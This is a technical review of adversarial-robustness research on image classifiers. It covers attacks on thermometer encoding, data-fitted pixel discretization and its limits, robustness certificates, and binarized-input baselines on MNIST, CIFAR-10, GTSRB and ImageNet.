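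Li and colleagues fooled the thermometer network without adversarial training on every image. Against the adversarially trained one, their attack succeeded 91.2% of the time, while BPDA succeeded 76.1% of the time. These rates cover only images that the network classified correctly without an attack, which was 88.5% of them, so the remaining robust accuracy is

$$88.5\% \times (1 - 0.912) \approx 8\%$$

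The table shows these results on the same scale as the earlier ones. Both networks were adversarially trained, and the perturbation budget is 0.031 throughout. The network with ordinary inputs has no encoder to replace, so BPDA is the same as plain PGD for it.

| Attack | Source | Thermometer codes | Ordinary inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LS-PGA | Athalye and colleagues | 80% | – |
| BPDA | Athalye and colleagues | 30% | 47% |
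| BPDA | Li and colleagues | 21% | 46% |
| NATTACK | Li and colleagues | 8% | 45% |

The ordinary network's accuracy barely moves from one attack to the next, while the thermometer network's keeps falling. Even BPDA was flattering the encoded network, as the crude substitute would lead one to expect. The 17-point gap between the networks grows to about 37 points. (For the ordinary network, Li and colleagues used only 1,000 test images because the attack was expensive, but sampling error on that scale is a few points at most.)

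Not every attack without gradients did well. ZOO, an attack that estimates the gradient by measuring how the loss responds to small changes in the input, fooled an undefended CIFAR-10 network on 99.3% of images and both thermometer networks on 0%. A small enough change leaves the code as it was, so such estimates are as empty as the true gradient. Another attack estimates gradients from random samples, and it succeeded on 42.3% of images against the adversarially trained thermometer network. Li and colleagues then changed it in stages:

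- Treating the clipping to the budget as part of the function under attack raised its success rate to 54.7%.
- Searching over a transformed version of the pixel values raised it to 83.3%.
- Rescaling the losses in each batch of samples raised it to 90.9%.

These changes adjust the search rather than add new ideas about the defense, and together they more than doubled the attack's success rate. Using only the first version of the attack, a researcher would have estimated the network's robust accuracy at about 51% instead of 8%.

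The attacks are independent of one another, but Hashemi and colleagues and Li and colleagues both used the networks that Athalye and colleagues had trained, so all of this evidence comes from one re-implementation. That re-implementation matched the original figures under LS-PGA, so only a large error would overturn the conclusion.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that tests whether language models can break published defenses, reports that later analysis has shown more than thirty peer-reviewed defenses to be ineffective. It also reports that gradient-free search alone often breaks a defense, though white-box attacks often do better. Against the adversarially trained thermometer network, white-box attacks did worse, probably because their gradients were only approximate.

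### Robust accuracy since 2018

Newer defenses have far surpassed the 47% that beat thermometer encoding. In April 2026, the best result for CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255 on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests defenses with a standard set of attacks, was 73.71%, with 93.68% accuracy on clean images. It came from a very large Wide ResNet from 2024 that had adversarial training and an additional 300 million synthetic images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranked this network first in June 2026. If the 79.16% claimed for thermometer encoding in 2018 had held up, it would have exceeded this record by more than five points.

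BPDA is still useful for checking such results. The second entry on RobustBench adds an operation called MeanSparse to the same network. It scored 75.28% under the standard attacks, which would have ranked it first, but attacks with BPDA lowered its accuracy to 73.10%.

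## Codebooks fitted to the pixels of a dataset

Rounding and thermometer encoding usually place their levels without regard to the images. Chen and colleagues studied whether a better choice of allowed values could make discretization work. In their example, each image is a single pixel, with a value near 0.6 in one class and near 1 in the other. If the allowed values are 0 and 1, both classes round to 1, and no classifier can tell them apart. If the allowed values are 0.6 and 1, the classes stay distinct, and the boundary between them is at 0.8. An attacker who can change the pixel by less than 0.2 cannot push an image at 0.6 or 1 across that boundary.

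Discretization replaces each pixel with the nearest codeword, or allowed value, from a codebook $C$. In a color image, each codeword is a whole color, made up of a red, a green and a blue value.

A good codebook needs separability, meaning that its codewords are far apart, and representativity, meaning that some classifier can still reach good accuracy on the discretized images. In the one-pixel example, the codewords 0 and 1 are as far apart as possible but don't represent the data. A codebook of all 256 shades would represent any image perfectly, but its codewords would be so close together that the smallest change would move a pixel to a different codeword.

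The distance between codewords determines how large a change the codebook can absorb. Suppose a pixel is at distance $a$ from its codeword, and every other codeword is at least $s$ away from that codeword. After a change of size ε, the pixel is at most $a + \varepsilon$ from its own codeword and at least $s - a - \varepsilon$ from any other. It therefore keeps its codeword whenever

$$2(a + \varepsilon) < s$$

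With codewords at 0.6 and 1, $s$ is 0.4. A pixel at 0.6 keeps its codeword under any change smaller than 0.2, but a pixel at 0.7 can lose it once the change reaches 0.1. Widely separated codewords therefore help little unless the pixels also lie close to them.

### Choosing codewords by frequency or by distance

The main algorithm of Chen and colleagues looks for pixel values that are common in the training images and far from one another. It can use any method of estimating how densely the training pixels cluster around a value, but in the experiments they simply counted exact matches. The algorithm takes a number of codewords $k$ and a distance $r$, and works as follows:

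1. Count how often each pixel value occurs in the training images.
2. Add the most frequent value to the codebook.
3. Delete every training pixel within distance $r$ of that value.
4. Repeat with the remaining pixels until the codebook has $k$ codewords.

The third step provides the separability. Without it, the algorithm would often pick several neighboring shades from the same crowded part of the range.

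They also tried k-medoids, a standard clustering method. It starts with $k$ randomly chosen training pixels as codewords and tries replacing each of them with other training pixels. It keeps a replacement if this lowers the total distance from all training pixels $P$ to their nearest codewords:

$$\mathrm{cost}(P, C) = \sum_{p \in P} \min_{c \in C} d(p, c)$$

The distance $d$ was the sum of the differences in the three color channels. Two other distance measures gave similar results. K-means, a related method known to be sensitive to outliers, did worse.

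The two algorithms can give different results, as a small example shows. The training set has 95 pixels on the 0–255 scale: 50 with the value 20, 40 with the value 32 and 5 with the value 120. The codebook has two codewords, $r$ is 16, and the attacker can change each pixel by up to 8.

| Codebook | Total distance | Boundary | Training pixels the attacker can move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 120 | 480 | 70 | None |
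| 20 and 32 | 440 | 26 | All 90 at 20 or 32 |
| 32 and 120 | 600 | 76 | None |

The frequency algorithm picks 20 first. It then deletes all the pixels at 20 and 32, which leaves 120 as the second codeword. The k-medoids algorithm picks 20 and 32, because the five pixels at 120 are too few to add much to the total distance. Its codebook is closer to the data on average, but it has a boundary between the two most common values, so an attacker can push pixels across it from both sides.

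The frequency algorithm's codebook also loses information, because it maps pixel values 20 and 32 to the same code. If the difference between them marks the edge of a dark object, that edge disappears from the classifier's input. Neither algorithm uses the class labels, so neither can check whether the differences it erases matter for classification.

### Two codewords on MNIST

Chen and colleagues tested the codebooks with BPDA, using the distance-weighted average of codewords as the smooth substitute. For each dataset, they first put the codebook in front of two networks, one trained on clean images and one trained adversarially, without retraining them. They then trained networks on discretized images for every dataset except ImageNet.

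The MNIST experiments used two codewords and set $r$ to 0.6. Black is by far the most common value, so it becomes the first codeword. The algorithm then deletes all values up to 0.6 and picks the second codeword from the bright end, at or close to 1. The boundary between the two codewords is therefore near 0.5. With a budget of 0.3, an attacker can push only pixels between about 0.2 and 0.8 across it, and MNIST has few such pixels.

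Placing the codebook in front of the clean-trained network raised its accuracy under attack from zero to 75.35%. The adversarially trained network improved from 92.72% to 97.24%. Accuracy on clean images fell by less than half a percentage point in both cases.

However, fitting the codebook to the data contributed nothing to these gains. Plain rounding to 0 or 1 gave 75.39% and 97.32%, and k-medoids gave 75.43% and 97.20%. All three methods produce almost the same two codewords because MNIST pixels already cluster at the ends of the range.

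Retraining on discretized images raised accuracy under attack from 75.35% to 80.91% with ordinary training, but lowered it with adversarial training. The retrained adversarial network reached 92.80%, more than four points lower than when the codebook was placed in front of the old network, and almost the same as with no codebook. The other two codebooks showed the same drop.

One possible reason is that the 97.24% is too high. The old network had learned to resist gradual changes of up to 0.3, but behind the codebook a pixel either stays the same or jumps from black to white. The network's gradients may poorly predict the effect of such jumps, so the attack may have missed adversarial images. Alternatively, adversarial training through the codebook may have worked badly because its inner attack relied on approximate gradients. An attacker could test the first explanation by computing adversarial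 images on the retrained network and trying them on the old one.

### Doubtful figures for Fashion-MNIST

Fashion-MNIST contains small grayscale pictures of clothing in the same format as MNIST. It should be a useful intermediate case, since clothing has more gray shades than handwriting. Chen and colleagues report that codebooks helped here as well. Under attack, the adversarially trained network had 87.38% accuracy without discretization, 95.78% with plain rounding to two values, and 97.24% with the frequency codebook.

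The last figure is probably a copying error. With the frequency codebook placed in front of already trained networks, all four Fashion-MNIST results (two on clean images and two under attack) match the MNIST results to two decimal places. Such a match is very unlikely by chance, since the images and networks differ.

The clean-trained network's reported accuracy of 99.10% on unattacked Fashion-MNIST images is also surprising, because good classifiers usually reach about 95%. The figures for k-medoids and plain rounding aren't exact duplicates, but their clean accuracies are equally high. The Fashion-MNIST results therefore add little to the evidence from MNIST.

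### Fitted and evenly spaced colors

Color images are a better test of whether fitting helps, because their pixels don't gather at two obvious values. Chen and colleagues used CIFAR-10, ImageNet and GTSRB, a German collection of traffic-sign photographs. Plain rounding treats each color channel separately, so its number of levels is not directly comparable with the number of codewords in a fitted codebook. Eight levels per channel allow 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 colors, so a fair comparison uses a fitted codebook of about 500 codewords.

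The table makes that comparison for codebooks placed in front of finished networks. Each cell gives the accuracy on clean images, then the accuracy under attack, both in percent.

| Dataset | Training images | No discretization | 500 fitted colors | 512 evenly spaced colors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Clean | 95.01 / 4.20 | 91.21 / 9.01 | 83.66 / 9.12 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 87.25 / 45.50 | 86.99 / 46.77 | 86.51 / 46.80 |
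| GTSRB | Clean | 97.35 / 7.83 | 96.82 / 15.49 | 95.06 / 18.28 |
| GTSRB | Adversarial | 94.11 / 74.34 | 93.98 / 75.54 | 93.08 / 74.46 |
| ImageNet | Clean | 94.50 / 27.50 | 92.10 / 34.80 | 88.10 / 30.80 |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 96.40 / 5.20 | 94.80 / 16.00 | 94.00 / 12.90 |

Fitting does help with representativity. In every row, the fitted colors preserve more clean accuracy than the evenly spaced ones, with a gap of 7.6 points for the clean-trained CIFAR-10 network. The k-medoids codebooks, which minimize the average distance to the data, did slightly better than the frequency algorithm's on clean-trained networks. With 300 codewords, a clean-trained ImageNet network had 92.30% clean accuracy with k-medoids and 89.30% with the frequency algorithm.

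On CIFAR-10, fitted and evenly spaced colors are about equally robust to attack. The best frequency codebook placed before the adversarially trained network had 300 codewords and gave 46.90% accuracy at an attack budget of 8/255, compared with 45.50% without discretization. Rounding each channel to 32 levels did slightly better, at 47.20%.

The result for 32 levels casts doubt on all these small gains. The levels are only about 8.2 shades apart, so an attacker with a budget of 8 can push every pixel value to a different level. Rounding this fine can hardly block the attack, yet the measured accuracy rose by 1.7 points. The approximate gradients probably weakened the attack slightly, in which case the 1.4-point gain from the fitted codebook is not evidence of protection either.

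### The cost of a small codebook

If 300 codewords are too close together to stop an attack, fewer codewords placed further apart might do better. The next table shows CIFAR-10 results as Chen and colleagues varied the size of the frequency codebook. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under attack, in percent.

| Codewords | Distance $r$ | Clean-trained network, codebook added | Retrained on clean images | Retrained adversarially |
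|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 64 | 39.60 / 18.70 | 79.90 / 46.00 | 78.70 / 40.20 |
| 10 | 64 | 42.70 / 16.40 | 81.60 / 43.40 | 81.00 / 43.80 |
| 50 | 48 | 67.70 / 12.50 | 89.70 / 37.10 | 84.80 / 43.80 |
| 100 | 16 | 86.30 / 7.60 | 92.80 / 23.90 | 85.40 / 44.40 |
| 300 | 16 | 91.30 / 7.60 | 94.40 / 20.50 | 86.80 / 46.60 |

Small codebooks greatly reduce accuracy. With ten colors, a network's accuracy on ordinary images fell from 95.01% to 42.70%. Much of this loss occurs because the network was not trained on such coarse images, and retraining on them raises accuracy to 81.60%. The remaining loss of 13 points is harder to recover, since ten colors merge many shades that help to distinguish objects.

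Larger codebooks offer so little protection because their smaller distance $r$ lets codewords lie closer together. When $r$ is 64, two codewords that differ only in their red value are at least 65 shades apart, so the boundary between them is at least 32.5 shades from each. A pixel can lie up to 24 shades from its codeword towards the other one and still withstand a change of 8. When $r$ is 16, the codewords may be only 17 shades apart and the boundary only 8.5 shades away. A change of 8 can then move a pixel across the boundary even if it starts just one shade from its codeword, on the side of the neighboring one. The codebooks that preserve accuracy on CIFAR-10 have almost no separability.

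The row for five codewords is remarkable if taken at face value. A network trained only on clean images, with its inputs reduced to five colors, had 46.00% accuracy under attack, slightly more than the 45.50% of the adversarially trained network with no discretization. The five-color network's clean accuracy was lower (79.90% compared with 87.25%).

The neighboring column makes this hard to believe, because adversarial training should not make a network easier to fool. The adversarially retrained network used the same five colors, so an attacker could change the same pixels in the same ways, yet its accuracy under attack was almost six points lower than after clean training. Plain rounding to two levels per channel produced the same reversal, with accuracy under attack of 46.44% after clean training and 38.32% after adversarial training.

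The attack on the clean-trained network may have been too weak. In a codebook this coarse, a pixel that changes codeword jumps by more than 64 shades, but a gradient describes only the effect of small changes. The gradients of a network trained on clean images may be especially misleading over such distances. A flaw in the adversarial training could also produce the reversal. The reversal did not appear on GTSRB, where adversarial training helped at every codebook size. A search with random samples, like the one that lowered the thermometer network's accuracy to 8%, would be a good check on the 46.00% figure.

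Chen and colleagues found that clean-trained networks were more robust with fewer codewords, which they attribute to the greater distances between codewords. Adversarially trained networks usually did better with more codewords. They suggest that these networks keep images further from their decision boundaries, so extra codewords improve image quality without making attacks much easier. This is plausible, but it also means that the best codebook for such a network barely changes the image.

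The adversarially retrained networks also failed to generalize. With 50 codewords on CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack was nearly 100% on the training images but never above 50% on the test images. Networks without discretization can have a similar gap. Chen and colleagues take it as a sign that the dataset is too small for learning robustness, and CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images were still too few with the codebook.

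### A one-step attack on ImageNet

Among color-image datasets, fitted codebooks appear to work best on ImageNet. With 500 codewords, the clean-trained network's accuracy under attack rose from 27.50% to 34.80%, and the adversarially trained network's from 5.20% to 16.00%. Both accuracies were three or four percentage points higher than with evenly spaced colors.

The baselines are odd, however, because the network trained on clean images looks five times as robust as the one trained on adversarial examples. This is at least partly because Chen and colleagues used only one attack step against the clean-trained ImageNet network but many in their other experiments. Buckman and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results showed that an undefended network can look far more robust after one step than after seven. The ImageNet results of 27.50% without a codebook and 34.80% with one are therefore very weak evidence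 of how the network would perform against a competent attacker.

The adversarially trained network's gain of almost 11 points is more interesting, because the attack clearly works on the undiscretized network, reducing its accuracy to 5.20%. But the defended network still misclassified 84% of the images under attack. The comparison between fitted and evenly spaced colors is less certain than on the other datasets. Every ImageNet percentage is a multiple of 0.1, which suggests a test on about 1,000 images. Each figure would have a sampling error of one to one and a half points, so a lead of three or four points may be partly due to chance.

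### From a positive answer to a negative one

Chen and colleagues first posted this work in May 2018 as *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Data-Specific Discretization*. Athalye and colleagues had recently broken most of the preprocessing defenses they examined, but Chen and colleagues claimed in the early versions that preprocessing could still help against a white-box attacker if the codewords came from the data. The final version, presented at the IEEE European Symposium on Security and Privacy in June 2019, had a new title with "Limitations" in place of "Improving". In its abstract, they argued that pixel discretization is "unlikely to work on all but the simplest of the datasets".

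The measurements in the 2019 paper could almost support either title. Adding a codebook of 300 fitted codewords in front of an already trained network raised accuracy under attack on each of CIFAR-10, GTSRB and ImageNet, for both clean-trained and adversarially trained networks.

The size of the gains supports the later conclusion. On CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, 300 codewords added about one point to the adversarially trained networks, the only ones that had much robustness beforehand. The networks that gained more still failed on most images. Plain rounding often worked just as well, which undermines the claim in the first title that codewords should be specific to the data. MNIST was the only dataset on which discretization greatly improved a network that was already hard to fool, and the fitted codewords there were the obvious ones, black and white.

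In the 2019 paper, Chen and colleagues also prove that a fitted codebook protects a classifier when the pixels form tight clusters that are far apart. They include this mathematical analysis because attack results alone cannot rule out a better codebook for natural images or a stronger attack that would lower the 97.24% result on MNIST.

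## Proofs and certificates of robustness for discretized images

Chen and colleagues proved their result for idealized images in which every pixel is a slightly noisy copy of one of a few true codewords. They modeled these images on the black and white clusters of MNIST pixels.

### Images built from true codewords

To generate an image, the model starts with a skeleton image $u$, in which every pixel is exactly one of $k$ true codewords $c_1^*, \dots, c_k^*$. Any two of these codewords are at least Γ apart. Noise then moves each pixel by at most Γ/8. All distances are in the maximum norm, so the distance between two colors is their largest difference in any channel.

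The frequency algorithm can find the codewords from training images if we also assume that each true codeword is common enough and that large noise is rarer than small noise. In the model, the probability of noise of size $t$ is proportional to $e^{-t^2/\sigma^2}$, where σ sets the spread. The most frequent pixel values then lie at or near the true codewords.

With high probability, every fitted codeword is within some distance ν (nu) of a true one. The formula for ν includes a correction for the size of the training set. With plenty of training pixels, the correction vanishes and leaves

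$$\nu \approx \sigma\sqrt{\log k}$$

For two codewords, ν is about 0.83σ, and for 300 it is about 2.4σ.

The result also assumes that the algorithm's deletion distance $r$ is 2ν. Two values within ν of the same true codeword are at most 2ν apart, so this $r$ is just large enough to stop the algorithm from picking both.

### Where the condition on Γ comes from

The main result is that if Γ is greater than 16ν, an attacker with a budget of up to 5ν cannot push any pixel to the wrong codeword. Chen and colleagues omit the proof, which they call straightforward. It needs only the triangle inequality, which states that the distance between two points is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third.

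Take a pixel whose true codeword is $c_i^*$. Noise moves it by at most Γ/8, the attacker moves it by at most ε, and the fitted codeword $c_i$ lies within ν of $c_i^*$. The attacked pixel $z$ is therefore fairly close to the right fitted codeword:

$$\|z - c_i\| \le \frac{\Gamma}{8} + \varepsilon + \nu$$

Every other true codeword is at least Γ away from $c_i^*$, so $z$ must be fairly far from any other fitted codeword $c_j$:

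$$\|z - c_j\| \ge \Gamma - \frac{\Gamma}{8} - \varepsilon - \nu$$

The pixel maps to the right codeword if the upper limit in the first line is below the lower limit in the second, which simplifies to

$$\varepsilon + \nu < \frac{3\Gamma}{8}$$

Setting ε to 5ν gives 6ν < 3Γ/8, or Γ > 16ν.

Suppose the true codewords are 40 and 200 on the 0–255 scale. Then Γ is 160 and noise can reach 20. If the fitted codewords are 31 and 191, ν is 9 and 16ν is 144, so the condition holds. Noise and an attack of 45 can together raise a pixel from 40 to 105. That is 74 from codeword 31 and 86 from 191, so the pixel still maps to 31. The attacker would need a budget of 51 to bring the pixel to 111, halfway between the fitted codewords.

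The factor of five is therefore a minimum. It applies when Γ is just above 16ν, and clusters that are further apart withstand more.

### What the network still has to do

Chen and colleagues describe the result as a fivefold boost in robustness. Discretization reduces an attack of size 5ν to a codeword change of size ν, in which each true codeword in the skeleton becomes some value within ν of it. In symbols, for any ε up to 5ν,

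$$\Pr\big[F(T(z)) = y \text{ for all } \|z - x\| \le \varepsilon\big] \;\ge\; \min_G \Pr\big[F(G(u)) = y\big]$$

where $F$ is the network, $T$ the discretization, and $G$ any such change of codewords. If the network tolerates every small change of this kind, it withstands the large attack.

In the example, the network receives 31 wherever the skeleton has 40, and the attacker cannot change this because the codebook was fixed before the attack. The network's robust accuracy therefore equals its accuracy on clean discretized images, even if the network itself has no resistance to adversarial examples.

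With inputs discretized to two codewords, the clean-trained network had 98.81% accuracy on clean images. If MNIST fit the model, the network would have kept that accuracy under attack, but BPDA lowered it to 75.35%. The gap comes from gray pixels, which break the assumption about noise. According to *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation* (2019), about 82% of MNIST pixels lie near 0 and 8% near 1. The other 10%, about 78 of the 784 pixels in an average image, lie in between.

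The codebook worked better in front of an adversarially trained network, which Chen and colleagues consider consistent with their analysis. In the idealized model, though, adversarial training would not help. It probably helps on MNIST because the attacker can still flip some gray pixels and the network has to classify the resulting images.

### Certifying one image at a time

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the prediction on a given image. The one that Chen and colleagues propose needs no assumptions about how images arise, because it checks every possibility:

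1. For each pixel, list the codewords it might reach. If its nearest codeword is at distance $a$, the list contains every codeword closer than $a + 2\varepsilon$.
2. Form every combination that takes one codeword from each pixel's list.
3. Run the network on all of these combinations. If it always gives the correct class, no attack within the budget can succeed.

The 2ε is there because the attacker can move a pixel ε away from its nearest codeword and at most ε closer to another. This rule can list codewords that the attacker cannot reach. With codewords at 0, 0.2 and 0.3 and a budget of 0.16, for example, a black pixel's list includes 0.3, although the attacker can raise the pixel only to 0.16, which maps to 0.2. These unnecessary entries may prevent a proof, but any proof found is still valid.

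With codewords 0 and 1, the lists are exact. A dark pixel with value $v$ is at distance $v$ from 0 and $1 - v$ from 1, so 1 is on its list if

$$1 - v < v + 2\varepsilon, \quad \text{or} \quad v > 0.5 - \varepsilon$$

The same holds in reverse for bright pixels. Only pixels within ε of 0.5 can switch. At ε = 0.1, these are the pixels between 0.4 and 0.6, a band a third as wide as at ε = 0.3.

Each switchable pixel doubles the number of combinations to check. Ten such pixels give 1,024 combinations, and 30 give about a billion. At a million images per second, checking every combination would take 18 minutes for an image with 30 switchable pixels and 36 years for one with 50.

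### The MNIST results

Chen and colleagues computed the certificate for all 10,000 MNIST test images, with two fitted codewords in front of an adversarially trained network. They left an image undecided if it had more combinations than a set limit.

| Budget | Limit on combinations | Certified | Failed | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 98.1% | 1.9% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 2³⁰ | 97.43% | 2.14% | 0.43% |
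| 0.10 | 2³⁰ | 96.43% | 2.27% | 1.3% |
| 0.15 | 2²⁶ | 69.01% | 1.81% | 29.18% |
| 0.20 | 2²⁵ | 24.96% | 0.66% | 74.38% |
| 0.25 | 2²⁵ | 10.37% | 0.15% | 89.48% |
| 0.30 | 2²⁵ | 4.31% | 0.02% | 95.67% |

At a budget of 0.1, the network is provably robust to any attack on 96.43% of the images. On another 2.27%, the check found a combination that the network gets wrong, and an attacker could produce it because the lists are exact for codewords 0 and 1. The robust accuracy on this test set is therefore between 96.43% and 97.73%.

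At 0.3, the check certified only 4.31% of images. It found successful attacks on just two images, and the other uncertified images had too many gray pixels to check. Part of the decline also comes from the limit itself, which was 16 times lower at 0.15 than at 0.1. An image with 28 switchable pixels would have received an answer under the higher limit but not under the lower one.

The network misclassifies 1.9% of the test images without any attack, so it can't be robust on them at any budget. Most of these images still count as undecided at a budget of 0.3, because the procedure skips images that have too many combinations, without testing even one combination.

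Chen and colleagues also extend the certificate from the test set to new images. They use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the share in a random sample is likely to be from the true share. They report with 99% confidence that certified accuracy on new images is at least 94.97% for a budget of 0.1 and 4.24% for 0.3. However, their formula reduces the measured share by 1.5 *percent*, whereas Hoeffding's inequality requires subtracting 1.5 *percentage points*. Correcting this barely changes the first bound, to 94.91%, but lowers the second substantially, to 2.79%.

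### From 4.31% to 97.24%

The same kind of defended network had 97.24% accuracy under BPDA at a budget of 0.3. The attack result is an upper bound on robust accuracy and the certified 4.31% is a lower bound, so the two results are consistent with any robust accuracy between them.

The network was robust on all but two of the roughly 433 images that the check decided. That rate may not hold for the undecided images, because the decided ones have the fewest gray pixels and so give an attacker the fewest options.

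A satisfiability solver can also prove robustness without checking every combination individually, because it can rule out huge numbers of them at once. *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (2017) uses a network that converts MNIST images to binary inputs, and encodes the question of whether an adversarial image exists as a logical formula with about five million clauses. The solver then searches for values that make the formula true or proves that there are none. The reported results use a budget of 1, which must mean a single shade out of 255, so they offer little guidance for a budget of 0.3.

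Most current work uses interval bound propagation. It starts with each pixel's lowest and highest possible values, then computes the lowest and highest possible output of every unit, layer by layer. If the lowest possible score of the correct class is above the highest possible score of every other class, the prediction can't change. One calculation covers every perturbation within the budget, however many gray pixels there are. But the ranges widen from layer to layer, so the method works well mainly on networks trained to keep them narrow.

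*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) combines training of this kind with a second objective, in which the network imitates an adversarially trained teacher. It reports the highest certified accuracy on MNIST among the methods it compares, 98.53% at a budget of 0.1 and 93.98% at 0.3. Chen and colleagues' 96.43% at a budget of 0.1 beat the 94.18% they cited as the state of the art, but it is now about two points behind. At 0.3, their result is almost 90 points behind.

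At a budget of 0.3, the teacher network had 93.83% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, yet a modern verifier failed to certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. The student has the same architecture and about the same accuracy under attack (94.64%), but 93.98% of its predictions come with a proof. A missing certificate may therefore mean that a network is hard to analyze, which could also explain the 95.67% of images left undecided for the discretized network.

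### A constant answer can be the wrong one

Even a complete certificate proves only that the prediction stays the same under every allowed perturbation. Certification assumes that the correct label also stays the same, which is doubtful when large perturbations are allowed.

Rounding each pixel to 0 or 1 erases a stroke drawn at a brightness of 0.49 on a black background. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) shows the effect on an MNIST classifier that thresholds its inputs and is therefore robust to changes of up to about 0.5. It presents pairs of images that people label as different digits but that become identical after thresholding, so the classifier confidently gives both the same label.

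*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) extends the finding to networks with certificates. It reports MNIST images within the certified budget that the network labels differently from a group of people. The networks were wrong on these images even though the proofs were valid.

### Binarized inputs as a baseline

An ordinary network that receives only black and white pixels is a surprisingly strong baseline for adversarially trained networks on MNIST. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, built one by rounding pixel values at 0.5 during both training and testing. They compared it with an ordinary network without rounding, the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, and a model of their own, which they tested with and without rounding. Their model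 learns what the images of each class look like and picks the class that best accounts for the input.

The evaluation ran many attacks on each image and kept the most successful one. Some attacks used substitute gradients, some estimated gradients numerically, and some used only the predicted label. The table gives accuracy under three kinds of budget, each limiting a different measure of the perturbation. The last column gives the median size of the smallest successful change to any one pixel value.

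| Network | Clean | Any pixel by 0.3 | Euclidean length 1.5 | Any 12 pixels | Median change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.1% | 0% | 8% | 19% | 0.08 |
| Ordinary, binarized | 98.5% | 64% | 3% | 38% | 0.34 |
| Adversarially trained | 98.8% | 88% | 35% | 0% | 0.34 |
| Class models | 99.0% | 8% | 80% | 78% | 0.23 |
| Class models, binarized | 99.0% | 77% | 39% | 82% | 0.44 |

Rounding alone raised the ordinary network's accuracy under attack from 0% to 64% at the usual MNIST budget of 0.3, and that of the class models from 8% to 77%. Schott and colleagues conclude that adversarial training is not much better than simple binarization. That is fair by the median perturbation needed to fool each network, which is 0.34 for both, but at a budget of 0.3 the adversarially trained network is 24 points more accurate. Its accuracy drops from 88% to 50% as the budget grows from 0.3 to 0.34,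 just beyond the budget used in training.

The 64% result is also a reason to doubt attack results from BPDA alone. The clean-trained network that Chen and colleagues retrained on two-codeword images had 80.91% accuracy under BPDA at the same budget. When Schott and colleagues tested the binarized network, its accuracy was 67% under the most effective single attack and 64% under the combination of attacks. The networks aren't identical, but a similar set of attacks would be worth trying on the network with the 97.24% figure.

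Binarization protects only against changes that are small at every pixel. A fully black pixel turns white once an attacker raises it by 0.5, and a Euclidean length of 1.5 is enough to do this to

$$\left(\frac{1.5}{0.5}\right)^2 = 9$$

pixels at once. Gray pixels cost even less. Under this budget the binarized network did slightly worse than the ordinary one, with 3% against 8%. The idealized model and the certificate both use the maximum norm, so their guarantees don't extend to attacks of this kind.

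### Thresholds learned by adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues looked inside their robust MNIST networks and found that adversarial training had produced something like discretization without any instruction to do so. The first layer had 32 filters, but the networks used only three. Each of these had a single nonzero weight, so it merely multiplied the pixel by a constant. Together with the rectifier that follows, it computes

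$$\max(\alpha x - \beta,\; 0)$$

for some constants α and β. If both are positive, the output is 0 for every pixel darker than β/α and rises steadily above that point. The rest of the network sees three copies of the image, each with a different threshold. This is close to a three-bit thermometer code with ramps in place of steps.

Such a filter ignores any change within the attacker's budget $\varepsilon$ to a pixel darker than $\beta/\alpha - \varepsilon$. (Mądry and colleagues give the limit as $\beta - \varepsilon$, which is correct only if $\alpha$ is 1.) If the threshold $\beta/\alpha$ is 0.4, an attacker with a budget of 0.3 can't raise a black pixel above it. The gradient for that pixel is zero, which is accurate because no change within the budget affects the filter's output. If the threshold were 0.2, the gradient at black would still be zero, but a change of 0.3 would affect the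 output, so the filter would only mask the gradient.

*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) examined whether these threshold filters are a sign of gradient masking. Networks with many of them were often vulnerable to gradient-free attacks, but some networks with more of them resisted those attacks better, so counting the filters cannot replace running the attacks.

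Thresholds alone were also not enough. Mądry and colleagues tried building the features they had found into a network by hand, without adversarial training, and a simple PGD attack fooled the network on every test image. A binarized network did much better in tests by Schott and colleagues, with 64% accuracy under attack. One likely reason is that a ramp is flat only for dark pixels, so lowering a white pixel from 1 to 0.7 changes the ramp's output, whereas rounding still gives 1.

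### Fewer training images

Thresholding can also reduce the amount of data that a robust classifier needs. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved this in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) by comparing two artificial two-class datasets.

In one dataset, the images of each class are normally distributed around a central image. In the other, every pixel is either −1 or 1 and matches its class's pattern slightly more than half the time. The settings make both datasets equally easy to classify without an attacker, and a single training example is enough for 99% accuracy.

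Learning from the normally distributed data requires many more examples when there is an attacker. For a fixed attack budget, the number of examples needed grows roughly with the square root of the number of pixels $d$, whatever the learning method. For MNIST-sized images, $\sqrt{d}$ is 28, although the theorem does not specify the constants.

For the binary data, linear classifiers also need many more examples. But if the classifier first replaces each value with its sign, one example is again enough. As in the idealized model of Chen and colleagues, thresholding recovers the original image exactly, because an attacker who can change each value by less than 1 can't change its sign.

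Schmidt and colleagues found the same benefit on real digits. Adding a thresholding layer during training greatly reduced the number of MNIST images needed for robustness. At a budget of 0.1, the layer brought a network close to the best published results of the time, with no other change to its architecture or training.

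## Why pixel discretization fails on natural images

Rounding to black and white works on MNIST because few pixels lie near the boundary between the two codewords. Pixels in photographs are spread across the color space, so any codebook involves what Chen and colleagues describe as a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. A coarse code gives many colors the same codeword, which may make images of different classes indistinguishable. A fine code keeps those images distinct, but its boundaries are so close together that a small change can push a pixel across one.

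A one-pixel image illustrates the trade-off between accuracy and the distance between codewords. The range from 0 to 1 is split into $m$ equal intervals, with even-numbered intervals belonging to class 0 and odd-numbered ones to class 1. The pixel is then discretized with $k$ codewords. If $k$ is much smaller than $m$, each codeword covers several intervals of both classes, and no classifier can recover the right class. If $k$ is close to $m$, accuracy can be high, but neighboring codewords are only about $1/m$ apart.

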